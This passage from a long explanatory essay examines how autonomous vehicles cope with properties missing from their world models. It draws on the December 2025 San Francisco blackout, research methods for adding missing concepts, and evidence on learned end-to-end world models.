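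Sometimes remote staff can't move the vehicle either. A deputy chief of San Francisco's fire department described such cases at a public hearing, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, an essay for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, raises the possibility that a vehicle's own software rejects everything the remote staff recommend.

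The last resort is the minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that a vehicle tries to reach when it can't safely continue its trip. A parking space is better than a hard shoulder, which is better than a traffic lane. But Smith has argued for years that the definition in SAE's standard J3016 should set a minimum level of safety that a stopped vehicle must meet. Pulling over can also be dangerous, as when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while doing so in October 2023.

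| Protection | When it operates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Occupancy | Always | Has no place for relations, intentions or rules |
| Worst-case bounds | Always | Depend on an assumed top speed, and can make the vehicle freeze |
| Operating restrictions | Whenever the company or a regulator has set them | Cover only conditions that people foresaw |
| Extra slowing | After an alarm | Does little against dangers such as deep water |
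| Remote help | After the vehicle sends a request | Takes time, and staff can serve only so many vehicles |
| Minimal risk condition | After the software or a person ends the trip | A stopped vehicle can block others |

### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software was designed to treat a junction with dark lights as a four-way stop, but in some cases a car would first request confirmation from remote staff that it could proceed, and wait for the answer. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post published days later, that it had introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment.

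Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. It detected dark traffic lights from about noon, and its cars had no notable trouble with them for some hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and answers slowed, so some cars stood still at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. The summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, misreports these stops as "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis", and KQED made the same mistake. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car. Waymo points out that ordinary congestion caused some of the stops. Its cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions successfully that day.

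Some people who had nothing to do with Waymo were seriously affected. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late because a stationary Waymo blocked it. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building, and a third delayed a public transport vehicle by 41 minutes. The agency identified 42 incidents involving automated vehicles, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It warns that staff were too busy to record everything, and that the effects of the stalled cars are hard to separate from those of the outage itself.

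None of these harms involved a collision. A robotaxi waiting at a junction can't run anyone over, and other drivers could probably get around a single one. Stopping was unsafe here because many cars stopped in the same part of the city on the same evening, when emergency crews most needed the streets.

### Why remote help fell short

Waymo's explanation is that too many requests arrived at once. Even a small excess can cause long delays. Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute. The queue stays short if 18 arrive each minute, but if 30 arrive, it grows by ten a minute. After ten minutes, a new request waits behind 100 others, which takes five minutes. In March 2026, according to KQED, Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. That is plenty if the cars run into trouble independently, but a blackout causes the same problem for all of them at once.

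Another possible explanation is that some cars lost contact with remote staff. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, though Waymo's filing doesn't mention this. Most cars eventually drove on, which fits a backlog better than a long loss of contact, but a short or local loss could have made the backlog worse. Smith speculates that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could also have lengthened the delays. He notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free them in a particular order.

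The backlog can't have caused every stop. At 2:20 p.m., more than two and a half hours before the surge in requests, firefighters arriving at the burning substation found a Waymo blocking traffic and had to move it themselves. The city's records don't include the reason it had stopped.

Emergency workers also had trouble reaching Waymo. Dispatchers made 31 calls to its hotline for first responders between about 3 and 8 p.m., and one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Suspending the service didn't clear the streets immediately. Reports to the city were most frequent between 6 and 8 p.m., and a Waymo manager told the hearing that the company had let trips in progress continue, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

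Whether the waiting cars had reached a minimal risk condition depends on how strictly one defines the term. They were stationary and stable, but a careful driver would not wait in the middle of a junction. By Smith's reasoning, a system that pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't is arguably not level 4, the SAE level at which a vehicle must reach a safe state without human help. Waymo later directed its cars to pull over and park, which is much closer to the intended meaning of a minimal risk condition.

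The cars' model may also have lacked a way to represent a blackout affecting many traffic lights. One dark light on an ordinary evening is unusual enough to justify asking remote staff, but during a blackout dark lights are expected. If the software recorded each light separately, it would record both situations the same way, although the car should ask in the first and drive on in the second. Waymo's remedy supports this reading. The company can now mark a whole region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. It also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark lights.

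These changes apply only to power failures. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (July 2026) reported that stalled Waymos had again contributed to gridlock in the city, this time during the Fourth of July celebrations.

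## How can a missing property or relation be added once it is found?

Slowing down, stopping and asking for help limit the harm from an omission but leave the schema unchanged, so the next vehicle in the same situation will have the same problem. To repair the omission in vehicles on the road, engineers have to add the missing property or relation and then change every program that should respond to it. Researchers have also built robots that do part of this work themselves, mostly in simulated buildings and in kitchens.

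### One new relation, from field report to fleet update

Suppose a company's vehicles use a schema like Autoware's, which classes a police officer as a "pedestrian". An officer holds up a hand to stop one of the vehicles at a junction, but the vehicle enters on a green light and brakes late for the cross traffic.

The field report may include only the late braking. An engineer would see the officer in the footage, but someone has to select that footage first. Marko and colleagues warn that monitoring produces huge amounts of data, and that the signs of a critical situation often come from several components. The engineer could search old logs for a pedestrian standing inside a junction while cars cross against a red light. The old schema can record all of that, so the search can find likely examples of the new relation even though no log records the relation itself.

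The team then has to define "this person is directing traffic", including whether it covers a road worker with a stop sign or a passer-by who helps after a crash. A yes-or-no field attached to the person would not be enough, because the planner also needs the instruction and the lanes it applies to. The team might therefore link the person to each lane that enters the junction, with the values "stop", "go" and "unknown". They would also need a rule for how long an instruction lasts once the officer is out of view, which was apparently the difficulty in Waymo's May 2026 crash.

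People now go back through the recordings and label who is directing whom. A single image is often not enough, because a wave takes a second or two. They also need many counterexamples, such as people hailing taxis. Suppose one pedestrian in 2,000 near junctions is directing traffic, and the retrained network detects 99% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 2,000 pedestrians, it would flag about one real traffic director and 20 other people. The team also has to check that retraining hasn't made the network worse at older tasks, such as detecting cyclists.

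The message that carries the object list needs a new field, and every program that reads or writes the message has to use the new definition. If the field records whether someone is directing traffic, can hold only "yes" or "no", and defaults to "no", a program that never fills it in will report that nobody is directing traffic. With "unknown" as the default, the planner can distinguish a junction where nobody is directing traffic from a program that hasn't been updated to fill in the field.

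Adding a property or relation to the world model does not by itself change how the vehicle drives, because the planner uses only the fields that its programmers or its training have connected to a decision.

| Software | What the record contains | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Old schema, old planner | Pedestrian in the junction, green light | Drive on |
| New schema, old planner | The same, plus "person signals stop to this lane" | Drive on |
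| New schema, new planner | The same, plus "person signals stop to this lane" | Wait |

In the second row, the situations with and without an officer now have different records but still lead to the same plan. The company can use a field in this state for testing, by recording its values across the fleet and comparing them with the footage before any vehicle acts on them.

The prediction software has to change too, because other drivers will also obey the officer and may set off on a red light. The planner needs a rule that the officer's signal overrides the traffic light. Obeying every flagged person would be dangerous with 20 false alarms for each real traffic director, since the vehicle could mistake someone hailing a taxi for a traffic director and drive through a red light. Stopping by mistake is usually less harmful than going by mistake, so the team might require much stronger evidence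 for "go" than for "stop".

Regression tests check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. The team replays its old scenarios, then adds new ones with two officers, an officer who goes out of view, and a person hailing a taxi. Marko and colleagues point out that related functions may also need changes. For example, the software that asks remote staff for help may need to include the officer's instruction in its request.

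Finally, the company has to work out which vehicles can use the update. Marko and colleagues expect fleets to contain many combinations of hardware and software, and an older camera may not show a hand signal clearly enough. A manufacturer can keep the common variants on site for physical tests, but it would have to test the others on "digital twins", virtual copies that need field data to be accurate. The whole process can take months, and Waymo needed six months after the May crash to finish its update.

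### Learning a new type of object

In the engineering route, a person has to notice the officer before anything is changed. Kuwertz automates the noticing and part of the repair in *Adaptive Umweltmodellierung für kognitive Systeme in offener Welt* ("adaptive world modelling for cognitive systems in an open world"), a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology doctoral thesis examined in 2020. The thesis starts with a world model in two parts. One part records the objects that a system currently observes. The other is a domain model, a description of the relevant types of object, which specialists write by hand at design time.

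A classifier gives each observed object a probability of belonging to each type. If an object fits none of the types well, the system can extend its domain model in five steps:

1. Measure how well the current model describes the surroundings, to decide whether it needs a change.
2. Detect the objects that it describes poorly.
3. Rate how relevant they are.
4. Group those that seem to belong to the same unknown type.
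5. Learn a definition from the group, and generalise it so that it also covers examples the system hasn't yet observed.

The risk is that the model grows with every odd object. Kuwertz's measures limit this by using the principle of minimum description length, which in its general form prefers the model with the lowest total of:

bits needed to describe the model + bits needed to describe the observations with its help

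An observation to which the model gives probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits to encode, so less likely observations take more bits. Suppose that a model without a type for e-scooters gives each one it encounters a probability of 1 in 4,096, which takes 12 bits. Adding the type raises the probability to 1 in 16, which takes 4 bits. If defining the type takes 200 bits, adding it reduces the total number of bits from the 26th e-scooter onwards.

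The principle favours common types, but a vehicle may urgently need a rare one. With the invented numbers in this calculation, three horse riders in a year would save only 24 bits, too few to justify their own type. Kuwertz rates relevance separately, and on a road that rating would have to include how much harm a mistake could do.

Kuwertz tested the approach in a simplified household scenario with a humanoid robot to show that it works in principle, and the thesis describes it as a first step. The approach seems best suited to missing classes. A police officer has the size, shape and speed of a pedestrian, so a classifier using only those features would not flag the officer as poorly described. The system would also have no driving rule for a newly learned type, so its planner would be in the same position as the one in the table's second row.

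### Finding the feature behind inconsistent feedback

People's reactions can reveal a missing feature even when every object looks familiar. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to a robot that shares its work with a person. For each action, the robot chooses one of four levels of autonomy: the person does the task, approves the action beforehand, supervises and can override, or lets the robot act alone. The robot learns to predict whether the person will approve, disapprove, override or give no signal.

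Suppose the person approves half of the robot's requests to open a closed door and rejects the other half. If people are mostly consistent, the robot's description of the door probably lacks something the person takes into account. Once the robot adds the door's size, it may find the person always approves light doors and always rejects heavy ones. This method adds the missing feature to the model used for planning, whereas Ramakrishnan and colleagues' blind-spot method only taught a program when to ask for help.

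A later paper by Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, *Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement*, gives a refined version of the algorithm:

1. Find a state in which the robot can't confidently predict the person's signal for some action.
2. Check that chance is an unlikely explanation. If a person is right 95% of the time and the right response is never to override, 12 or more overrides in 40 encounters have a probability below one in a million.
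3. Search the features that the robot has available but doesn't use for planning, and pick those most likely to explain the signals.
4. Train a new predictor with each candidate on 75% of the data and test it on the rest.
5. Add the best candidate if the new predictor's score (a correlation between predicted and actual signals) is above 0.5 and at least 0.05 higher than before.

Both papers set δ, the parameter for the first step, to 0.95. That value would flag a state only if each of the four signals had a probability of 5% or less, which is impossible because the four probabilities must add up to 100%. The intended value was presumably about 0.05, which flags a state when no signal has a probability above 95%.

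Basich and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated robot that delivers parcels on a university campus. In its planning, the robot at first considered only the traffic at crosswalks and whether doors were open. The simulated person also considered the visibility at crosswalks, the number of pedestrians, and the size and opening mechanism of doors. To make the task harder, the designers added misleading clues. In one building, for example, a door's colour was perfectly correlated with its size.

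Over 200 deliveries between random rooms, the robot added all four features it needed. It couldn't measure pedestrian traffic, so it used the time of day. By the end, it chose the best level of autonomy in nearly all states, and in over 90% of those it had visited. A robot with a fixed model stayed at about 93% of all states, which was that high only because most states contained no obstacle and needed no help. The fixed-model robot also kept asking for help at the same rate, while the other had begun to ask less often.

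A robot needed varied experience to discover a missing feature. In the 2020 experiments, a robot that repeated a single route crossed only one crosswalk and never discovered a missing crosswalk feature. On a small physical robot, the newer algorithm found the difference between push and pull doors. The robot then tried one more pull door, because it hadn't established whether the problem was that particular door or pull doors in general. After another refusal, it took a longer route with only push doors.

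This method has come closer to real driving than the other two. In *Competence-Aware Systems*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2022) analysed when two safety drivers overrode a prototype automated vehicle, and found that the features associated with overrides differed considerably between the drivers. They also set up two driving simulations, one on a map of Amherst, Massachusetts. But with the prototype they only analysed the overrides, and the vehicle did not add features to its own model on the road.

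One of their examples shows why a company couldn't simply accept every feature the algorithm found. A vehicle waits behind an obstacle because traffic is coming the other way. Cars queue behind the vehicle, and the person inside feels pressured and takes over. The missing feature is the queue, which explains the override but doesn't make waiting any less safe. Learning to predict such overrides would improve the vehicle's model of its driver, but perhaps not its model of the road.

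Rare situations are a second obstacle. If an officer overrides a green light at one junction in 1,000, a model without that relation will group those junctions with all the other green lights. Almost all of the safety driver's signals in that state will agree, so the algorithm won't flag it. A lower threshold would flag many states because of ordinary human error.

The algorithm can also choose only among features that the system already computes. Basich and colleagues prove that it eventually resolves every state if it gets enough consistent feedback and the robot has access to all the features the person uses. The second condition may hold for a gap in a planner's input, such as Autoware's flag for stationary objects. If no program computes "is directing traffic", the algorithm can at best find a substitute such as a yellow jacket, which many road workers also wear. Basich and colleagues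 suggest that when their assumptions fail, developers could still use the method to identify missing features and then change the planning model through a software update. This may be the method's most realistic use in vehicles.

### Proposing a fact and testing it

A robot can also form a hypothesis and act to test it. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) applies this approach to a household robot. The robot's model consists of facts, such as "the plate is in the fridge", and actions with their preconditions and effects.

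When the robot receives an instruction, software translates it into a formal goal and compares the goal with the robot's world model. If the instruction is "deliver a zero-sugar drink to the table", both the drink and the property "zero-sugar" may be missing from the world model. The language model GPT-4.1 then proposes where a drink might be and which drink might be sugar-free. A proposal can be about whether an object exists, what attributes it has or what effect an action has. Each proposal includes the change it would make to the world model and the conditions under which the robot can check it. For instance, the robot has to be holding the can to read its label.

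The planner adds these checks to its plan. Any action that relies on an unchecked proposal carries a penalty of 10 instead of 1, so the planner tends to schedule the check first. It plans as if each check will succeed. If one fails, the robot records the failure, queries the language model for another proposal and plans again.

In the drink task, the robot took a can from the fridge, saw that it was the ordinary version, and then found the right one on the kitchen island. Another robot had to set a microwave to 40 seconds without knowing what the "increase" button did. It first guessed that each press added 10 seconds, observed that a press added 5, corrected its model and set the right time.

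Planning with one set of proposals at a time also saves computation. Let *b* be the number of possible actions at each step, *d* the number of steps, and *m* the number of unknown facts with *k* possible values each. Xiao and colleagues compare the worst cases:

planning over all the uncertainty at once: (*b* · *k*ᵐ)ᵈ

planning separately for each set of proposals: *k*ᵐ · *b*ᵈ

With four actions, five steps and three yes-or-no unknowns, these come to about 33.6 million and 8,192 possibilities.

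Xiao and colleagues tested planners in two simulations. In one, robots processed three to eight blocks with machines whose effects they didn't know, and half of the machines had no label. The other had eight tasks in five virtual houses, with an average of 52 objects per house. Planners that couldn't extend their model consistently failed in the block simulation. Planners that treated proposed additions to the model as uncertain did better than those that treated them as facts, and the same pattern appeared in a real home, where the robot attempted five tasks three times each. In the home, the researchers repeated failed movements until they worked and put dropped objects back by hand, so those results measure planning rather than the reliability of the whole robot.

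The main obstacle to using this approach on a road is that Xiao and colleagues assume the instruction names the missing concept. A person who asks for a zero-sugar drink has told the robot that sugar content matters, but a passenger who asks for the railway station doesn't mention traffic directors. The researchers hope to find missing concepts by analysing failures, which would be closer to what a vehicle needs.

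Time is another obstacle, because one round of proposing and planning took nearly eight seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 110 metres in that time. The checks would also have to change, since a household robot can safely press the wrong light switch, but a vehicle shouldn't drive over an object to find out whether it is rigid. The vehicle could check some proposals by watching, perhaps by waiting to see whether other drivers obey the person in the junction. The household system also accepts some proposals without any check, including that a toaster toasts what is placed in it, and its planner doesn't account for how bad the consequences of a wrong proposal would be.

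### Should a vehicle extend its model while driving?

The main argument for learning on the road is speed. While engineers spend months on an update, every vehicle in the fleet has the same known omission. Basich and colleagues stress that their method runs automatically during operation and requires no extra work from the person. Marko and colleagues also list software that learns new situations as a long-term goal, and don't rule out its learning while the vehicle is driving.

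One objection is that a new concept may be wrong. In the household tests, a robot could mistake a fish burger for a chicken burger while checking its proposal and carry on with the wrong one. On a road, a car might see someone wave just as traffic happens to stop, and conclude that the person is directing traffic.

The other objection is that safety test results apply to the software that engineers tested. If a vehicle later adds a relation, those results no longer fully describe it. A fleet of 3,000 vehicles that learned separately could end up with 3,000 different models. If the company found a fault in one vehicle after a crash, it couldn't assume that the others had the same fault or that they were free of it.

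Marko and colleagues suggest a safety supervisor, a separate program that monitors the learning component and switches to a safe fallback when it detects a violation. This would help with violations the supervisor can measure, such as too small a gap to the car ahead. But a supervisor with the same schema as the planner couldn't detect that the vehicle had ignored an officer. They also suggest building safety objectives into the rewards from which the software learns, but this has a similar weakness, because someone must first express the objective in terms the software can record.

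A more limited form of learning might be defensible, in which a vehicle uses an unapproved concept only to become more cautious. For instance, it could ask remote staff about a person who might be directing traffic, but it could never use the concept to justify driving through a red light. The robots in Basich and colleagues' work were similarly restricted. At first, a person had to do the task or approve it when they reached an obstacle. But this kind of caution can cause problems when many cars ask for help at once, as happened during the San Francisco power outage.

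In the process that Marko and colleagues describe in most detail, the learning takes place at the manufacturer rather than in the moving vehicle. Built-in monitors record unfamiliar situations and send the data to the manufacturer. If a function proves unsafe, the vehicles stop using it at once, or use it only where a failure would not be critical. Engineers then find the cause, change the software, test it and send out the update. They also turn the recorded situations into new test scenarios, so a junction with a police officer would remain in the test set for later versions.

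This keeps vehicles in a fleet from developing different private models, but a bad change is still possible. Marko and colleagues consider it very hard to guarantee safety after either kind of learning, partly because a repair can have side effects on functions that had already passed their tests. They therefore call for some form of recertification after changes. The white paper identifies what such a process needs but reports no trial of how quickly or reliably it would work.

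Requiring renewed approval also makes it harder to repair vehicles quickly. Marko and colleagues want fast repairs, partly because customers lose trust when a function stays switched off, but they acknowledge that certification is often a matter of cost. If every update needed the same expensive approval, a company would have a reason to hold repairs back and submit several together. Its vehicles would meanwhile keep omissions that its engineers already knew how to fix. The approval rules need to specify how much new evidence a small change requires.

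## Do learned world models and end-to-end driving remove the problem?

The main alternative to a schema, in which developers have to name, label and test every new relation, is end-to-end driving. A trained neural network turns sensor data directly into a path, or into steering and acceleration commands. Developers often train such networks with a learned "world model", which is a network trained to predict how a scene will develop. Nobody lists what its internal features stand for, whereas a schema-based world model is a record whose fields designers list and software fills.

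### How a learned world model works

The driver-assistance company comma.ai has published an unusually detailed example. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, describe a system that generates video of a drive one image at a time:

1. An encoder compresses each camera image. An image of 128 by 256 pixels has 98,304 colour values, which the encoder reduces to 2,048 numbers.
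2. A second network takes the compressed images from the last two seconds, the car's position and orientation at each moment, and the position that its next action will bring it to.
3. The second network predicts the next compressed image, starting from random noise and refining it in 15 steps.
4. The system adds this image to the history and repeats the process, five times for each second of simulated driving.

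The compressed images are the model's internal state. The prediction depends on the action, so steering left produces a different video from steering right. The second network also receives one second of real video from later in the recorded drive, which pulls the simulated drive back towards what the human driver did.

This world model is a simulator for training a separate network, the policy, to drive, and comma.ai installs only the policy in vehicles. Waymo (2026) also uses its model, the Waymo World Model, for simulation. It is based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and generates camera images and lidar data. The blog post *World Modeling for Physical AI*, by kashyap7x, describes similar simulators from Nvidia and the British developer Wayve, whose model is called GAIA-3.

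Other researchers use a learned model to choose actions. In *Dream to Drive* (Nachkov, Paudel and colleagues, 2025), a simulated car predicts several possible trajectories, scores them and bases its next action on the best. In *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), the world model's internal state feeds directly into a planner.

This difference matters because a model used only in training doesn't give the vehicle a richer record of its surroundings while it drives. The vehicle responds only to what its policy has learned to detect, even if the simulator can represent more.

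### The case that learning removes the limit

A network trained to predict video can learn to use a flashing indicator, which Autoware's object message can't record. The light often precedes a lane change, so using it reduces prediction error. Nobody has to define "indicator", label examples or change the message format. The same training could preserve information about a tow bar, a white cane, or how two people hold their arms when carrying a pane of glass.

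There is some evidence that learned world models can represent properties their designers did not specify. In one of comma.ai's simulated drives, a traffic light turns green, although the world model has no field for traffic lights. This evidence is limited because the network had also received images from the end of the drive, which could have shown the green light. The policies that comma.ai trained in simulation learned to stay in lane and change lanes without hand-written driving rules.

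A vision-language-action model starts from a network trained on general images and text and also learns to output driving actions, so it can draw on knowledge from outside driving. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, considers such models particularly promising in rare and ambiguous situations. For example, general images and text contain many police officers directing traffic, while a driving data set may contain only a few.

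Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model of this kind that writes out its reasoning before it plans. The model takes images from several cameras and the car's recent motion, produces a short text linking something visible to a driving decision, and then generates a path of 64 points covering about six seconds. The text could express a relation such as "the officer is holding back this lane", and the model can act on that relation because the path depends on the text.

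### What designers still choose

Even without a schema, designers decide what information reaches the network and what it must produce. The driving planner in *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* relies on a world model that receives five past images from one forward-facing camera, so the world model cannot represent a cyclist approaching from behind.

Low resolution can also remove a cue. In simulated images from *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026), a pedestrian 30 m away fills 49 by 92 pixels of a 1920-by-1080 image. At the lower resolution of comma.ai's world model, with the same field of view, she would fill about 7 by 11 pixels, and her raised hand might fill only one. A narrower field of view would show her larger, but a policy can't learn to obey a signal that its training images are too coarse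 to show.

Compression affects some properties more than others. Goff and colleagues used another network to estimate motion and lane positions from images before and after compression. The average error in forward speed rose 28%, from 0.46 to 0.59 metres per second, while the error in lane-line position rose only 1%.

The policy also receives features from only the last two seconds, so if a lorry hides a police officer for three seconds, the officer's earlier signal is no longer in the policy's input. A similar loss may have contributed to Waymo's crash at a police-controlled junction.

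Training targets can reintroduce properties that designers named in advance. The part of comma.ai's policy that extracts features from images learns to do so by predicting lane lines, road edges, the vehicle ahead and the car's own path. Goff and colleagues also limit this part's output to roughly 700 bits, about as much as 88 characters of plain text, because a policy with more information could learn to exploit flaws in the simulator. But the limit makes training strongly favor discarding anything that doesn't help predict the targets.

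Some learned world models still take input that follows a fixed schema. The model in *Dream to Drive* receives the positions of road users, the road layout and traffic lights, so it can't learn about a tow bar, which isn't in that input. Karlsson, Carballo and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive World Models from Real-World Partial Observations*, accept that nobody can define every kind of object in advance. They divide the surroundings into "road" and "not-road", which puts a concrete block and an empty bag in the same category.

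The output format also limits what a learned policy can do. The comma.ai policy controls the car through a desired curvature and acceleration, so it cannot sound the horn, even if its features show that a driver ahead is reversing without looking.

### How training can discard a rare cue

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a company trains a network on 100,000 clips to predict the path a human driver took. In ten of the clips, an officer stops the car at a green light. If the network's predictions don't account for the officer, its predicted path in those ten clips is off by an average of 10 m instead of 0.4 m.

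| What the network could learn | Error removed per clip | Clips affected | Reduction in average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| To obey the officer | 9.6 m | 10 | 0.96 mm |
| To locate lane lines slightly better | 1 cm | 100,000 | 10 mm |

If the network can learn only one of these, training will favour the lane lines, because they reduce the average error ten times as much. A larger network might learn both. But learning to obey officers would still reduce the average error by only 0.96 mm, so training would encourage it only weakly, and engineers who looked only at the average would hardly notice whether the network had learned it.

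The company could count each officer clip 100 times during training. Obeying the officer would then reduce the weighted average by about 95 mm, far more than the improvement from the lane lines. But somebody would first have to realise that officers matter and find the ten clips, which is much the same work as finding a relation that is missing from a schema.

Results from comma.ai show that an average can be misleading. Goff and colleagues compared policies trained on recorded drives alone, policies trained in a simulator that shifts the viewpoint of recorded images, and policies trained in the learned world model.

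| Test | Recorded drives | Shifted images | Learned world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled into a good lane position | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Completed a lane change | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Average path error on recorded drives | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |

The policy with the lowest average error drove worst. It had not been trained to recover from its own small mistakes, which don't occur in recordings of human drivers. This is a different problem from a rare cue, but the average error still didn't reveal a serious weakness.

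### Tests on rare situations

Ordinary driving data provide little evidence of whether a network retains rare cues. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *WOD-E2E* that some studies found a program could do well on nuScenes, a popular data set, by extending the car's past motion without using the cameras.

Xu and colleagues at Waymo collected 4,021 segments of unusual driving in 11 categories, including construction zones, special vehicles and debris. To measure how rare such events are, they applied their selection method to about 6.4 million miles of logs. Automated rules and language models picked out 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or 0.03% of the original mileage.

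In this test, people rate three possible paths for each situation from 0 to 10, and a system scores well if its path is close to one they rated highly. A system can therefore get credit for avoiding a flock of birds that nobody labelled. By contrast, the score in NAVSIM, another driving test, requires the annotated positions and movements of road users.

*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* compares the NAVSIM scores of the same planner with and without the learned world model, using the same data and training budget. This fairly measures the model's contribution to driving among annotated road users, but it can't show whether the model helps with things nobody annotated.

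Xu and colleagues' collection has a related weakness. Their automated rules use existing labels for objects, tracks and maps, so the rules could easily miss a situation that those labels can't describe. One category of scenes was picked by hand, which partly makes up for this.

*Alpamayo-R1* compares a driving model that writes out its reasoning with a version that predicts only a path. The reasoning model planned up to 12% more accurately in challenging cases. In simulation, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. In road tests, it responded in 99 milliseconds, which is fast enough for driving. Nvidia also notes that Poutine, another driving model that reasons in words, won Waymo's 2025 challenge for camera-based end-to-end driving.

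These results are good evidence that reasoning helps an end-to-end system in difficult situations. But Nvidia compared two end-to-end systems, so the results don't show that an end-to-end system has fewer omissions than one with a schema. Nvidia also describes end-to-end systems trained by imitating human drivers as "brittle" in rare, safety-critical situations, which suggests that removing the schema was not enough to solve the problem.

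Researchers also have to decide which situations count as rare. *SteerVLA* (2026) selects 11 categories from the simulated test Bench2Drive, such as yielding to an emergency vehicle, and compares its model with an earlier one, SimLingo. The overall score weights each category by its number of routes. If a category had two routes out of 100, a system could fail both completely and lose at most two points out of 100.

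There is less evidence from real roads. According to kashyap7x, a policy trained partly with World Engine, a system that generates rare traffic conflicts, drove 200 km in Shanghai without manual intervention, handling construction zones and partly hidden pedestrians. If interventions occur at random, this result shows with 95% confidence only that they happen less than once every 67 km on average. It provides almost no evidence about one-in-a-million events.

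### Looking for a property inside a network

Engineers can't read a network's features like a list of fields, but they can test for a particular property with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the property from the network's internal numbers. If the probe succeeds on new examples, those numbers contain information about the property in an easily readable form.

Theodoridis and colleagues applied probes to six vision-language models small enough to be candidates to run on a car's computer. They made sets of simulated images that differed in only one property, such as which of a truck's indicators was lit.

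The probes could easily detect whether a pedestrian was present at up to 20 m, but were less reliable beyond that. They could also identify the lit indicator at short range, but from 20 m onwards the models kept too little information about it. A car at 50 km/h covers 20 m in 1.4 seconds, so this information could arrive too late to be useful. The probes could barely detect which way a pedestrian was walking even at 5 m, although her direction can indicate whether she is about to step into the road. A model trained further on driving questions had much the same weaknesses.

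Sometimes a model had the information and didn't use it. With the truck 5 m away, a probe could identify the lit indicator almost perfectly from InternVL3.5's last layer, while the model's own answers were close to guesses. This resembles a schema with a new field that no planner reads. So a successful probe doesn't prove that a network will act on a property, as *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) warns.

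A failed probe doesn't prove that the network lacks the property either, because the network may store it in a more complicated form. The models also answered questions instead of driving, and most of the images were simulated. The findings do show that a camera image can contain a cue that a network fails to keep, even if no designer excluded it.

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied networks that control or predict driving. They used probes to read each network's internal predictions of where nearby vehicles would go. Before simulated collisions, the signal for the area close to the car became strong only in the last second, too late to avoid a crash.

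They then changed the networks' internal predictions about a neighbouring vehicle. The car's planned path, which they read with another probe, changed in 36 of 59 cases for one network, 37 of 58 for the second and 40 of 64 for the third. This is stronger evidence than a probe alone provides, because it shows that the predictions affect the plan.

Jeon and colleagues also found that removing all the other vehicles from a scene, which should make driving easier, made the networks drive off the road more often. The networks apparently depended on other vehicles in ways unrelated to avoiding them. Designers could hardly build such a dependence into a schema by accident, but a network can learn one from data in which other vehicles are nearly always present.

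### Reading a list or testing behaviour

An engineer can read Autoware's object message and see that it has no field for towing. To find out whether a network represents towing, the engineer needs a probe with suitable examples, or pairs of scenes that differ only in whether one vehicle is towing another. If the network plans the same path in both scenes when the paths should differ, it either does not represent the relation or does not use it in planning. If the paths do differ, the network may still be reacting to something else, such as the tow truck's flashing lights.

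Both methods require the engineer to think of towing first. A network may therefore have fewer omissions than a schema, but engineers will find it harder to identify the rest.

Generative models could make paired tests much easier to create. Waymo's engineers can change a simulated scene with a written instruction or a new layout, so they could presumably simulate the same junction with and without an officer. The test would be useful only if the simulated officer gestured like a real one.

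A world model's ability to generate a scene doesn't guarantee that the vehicle will handle it. When Waymo announced its world model in February 2026, the examples included a flooded suburban street. In April, one of Waymo's cars drove into floodwater in San Antonio.

A company can correct an end-to-end network by adding examples and retraining it, without changing a message format or the programs that read those messages. But retraining can also alter how the network drives in unrelated situations.

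Learning probably reduces omissions of common visible cues, such as turn indicators, because these cues occur often enough to improve predictions. The argument is much weaker for rare cues, since it depends on whether knowledge from general images and text carries over to driving, and the published tests cover only kinds of situation that somebody had already thought of.

### Systems that keep both

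Many developers combine learned features with an explicit record. Goff and colleagues tested a version of comma.ai's system on the road in which the learned policy steers, while conventional cruise control sets the speed using radar and a detector for the car ahead. About 500 users drove with it for two months. With the policy trained in the learned world model, they had the system switched on for 52% of the distance they drove. This shows that the combination is useful as driver assistance, but a human was always responsible for noticing what it missed.

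The large simulators are hybrids too. According to kashyap7x, those from Nvidia, Wayve and Waymo first generate a structured layout of the road and its users, then turn it into realistic sensor data. The layout makes the simulation easier to control. But if the layout can't represent that two pedestrians are carrying the same pane of glass, the simulator may seldom produce that scene unless an engineer describes it in words.

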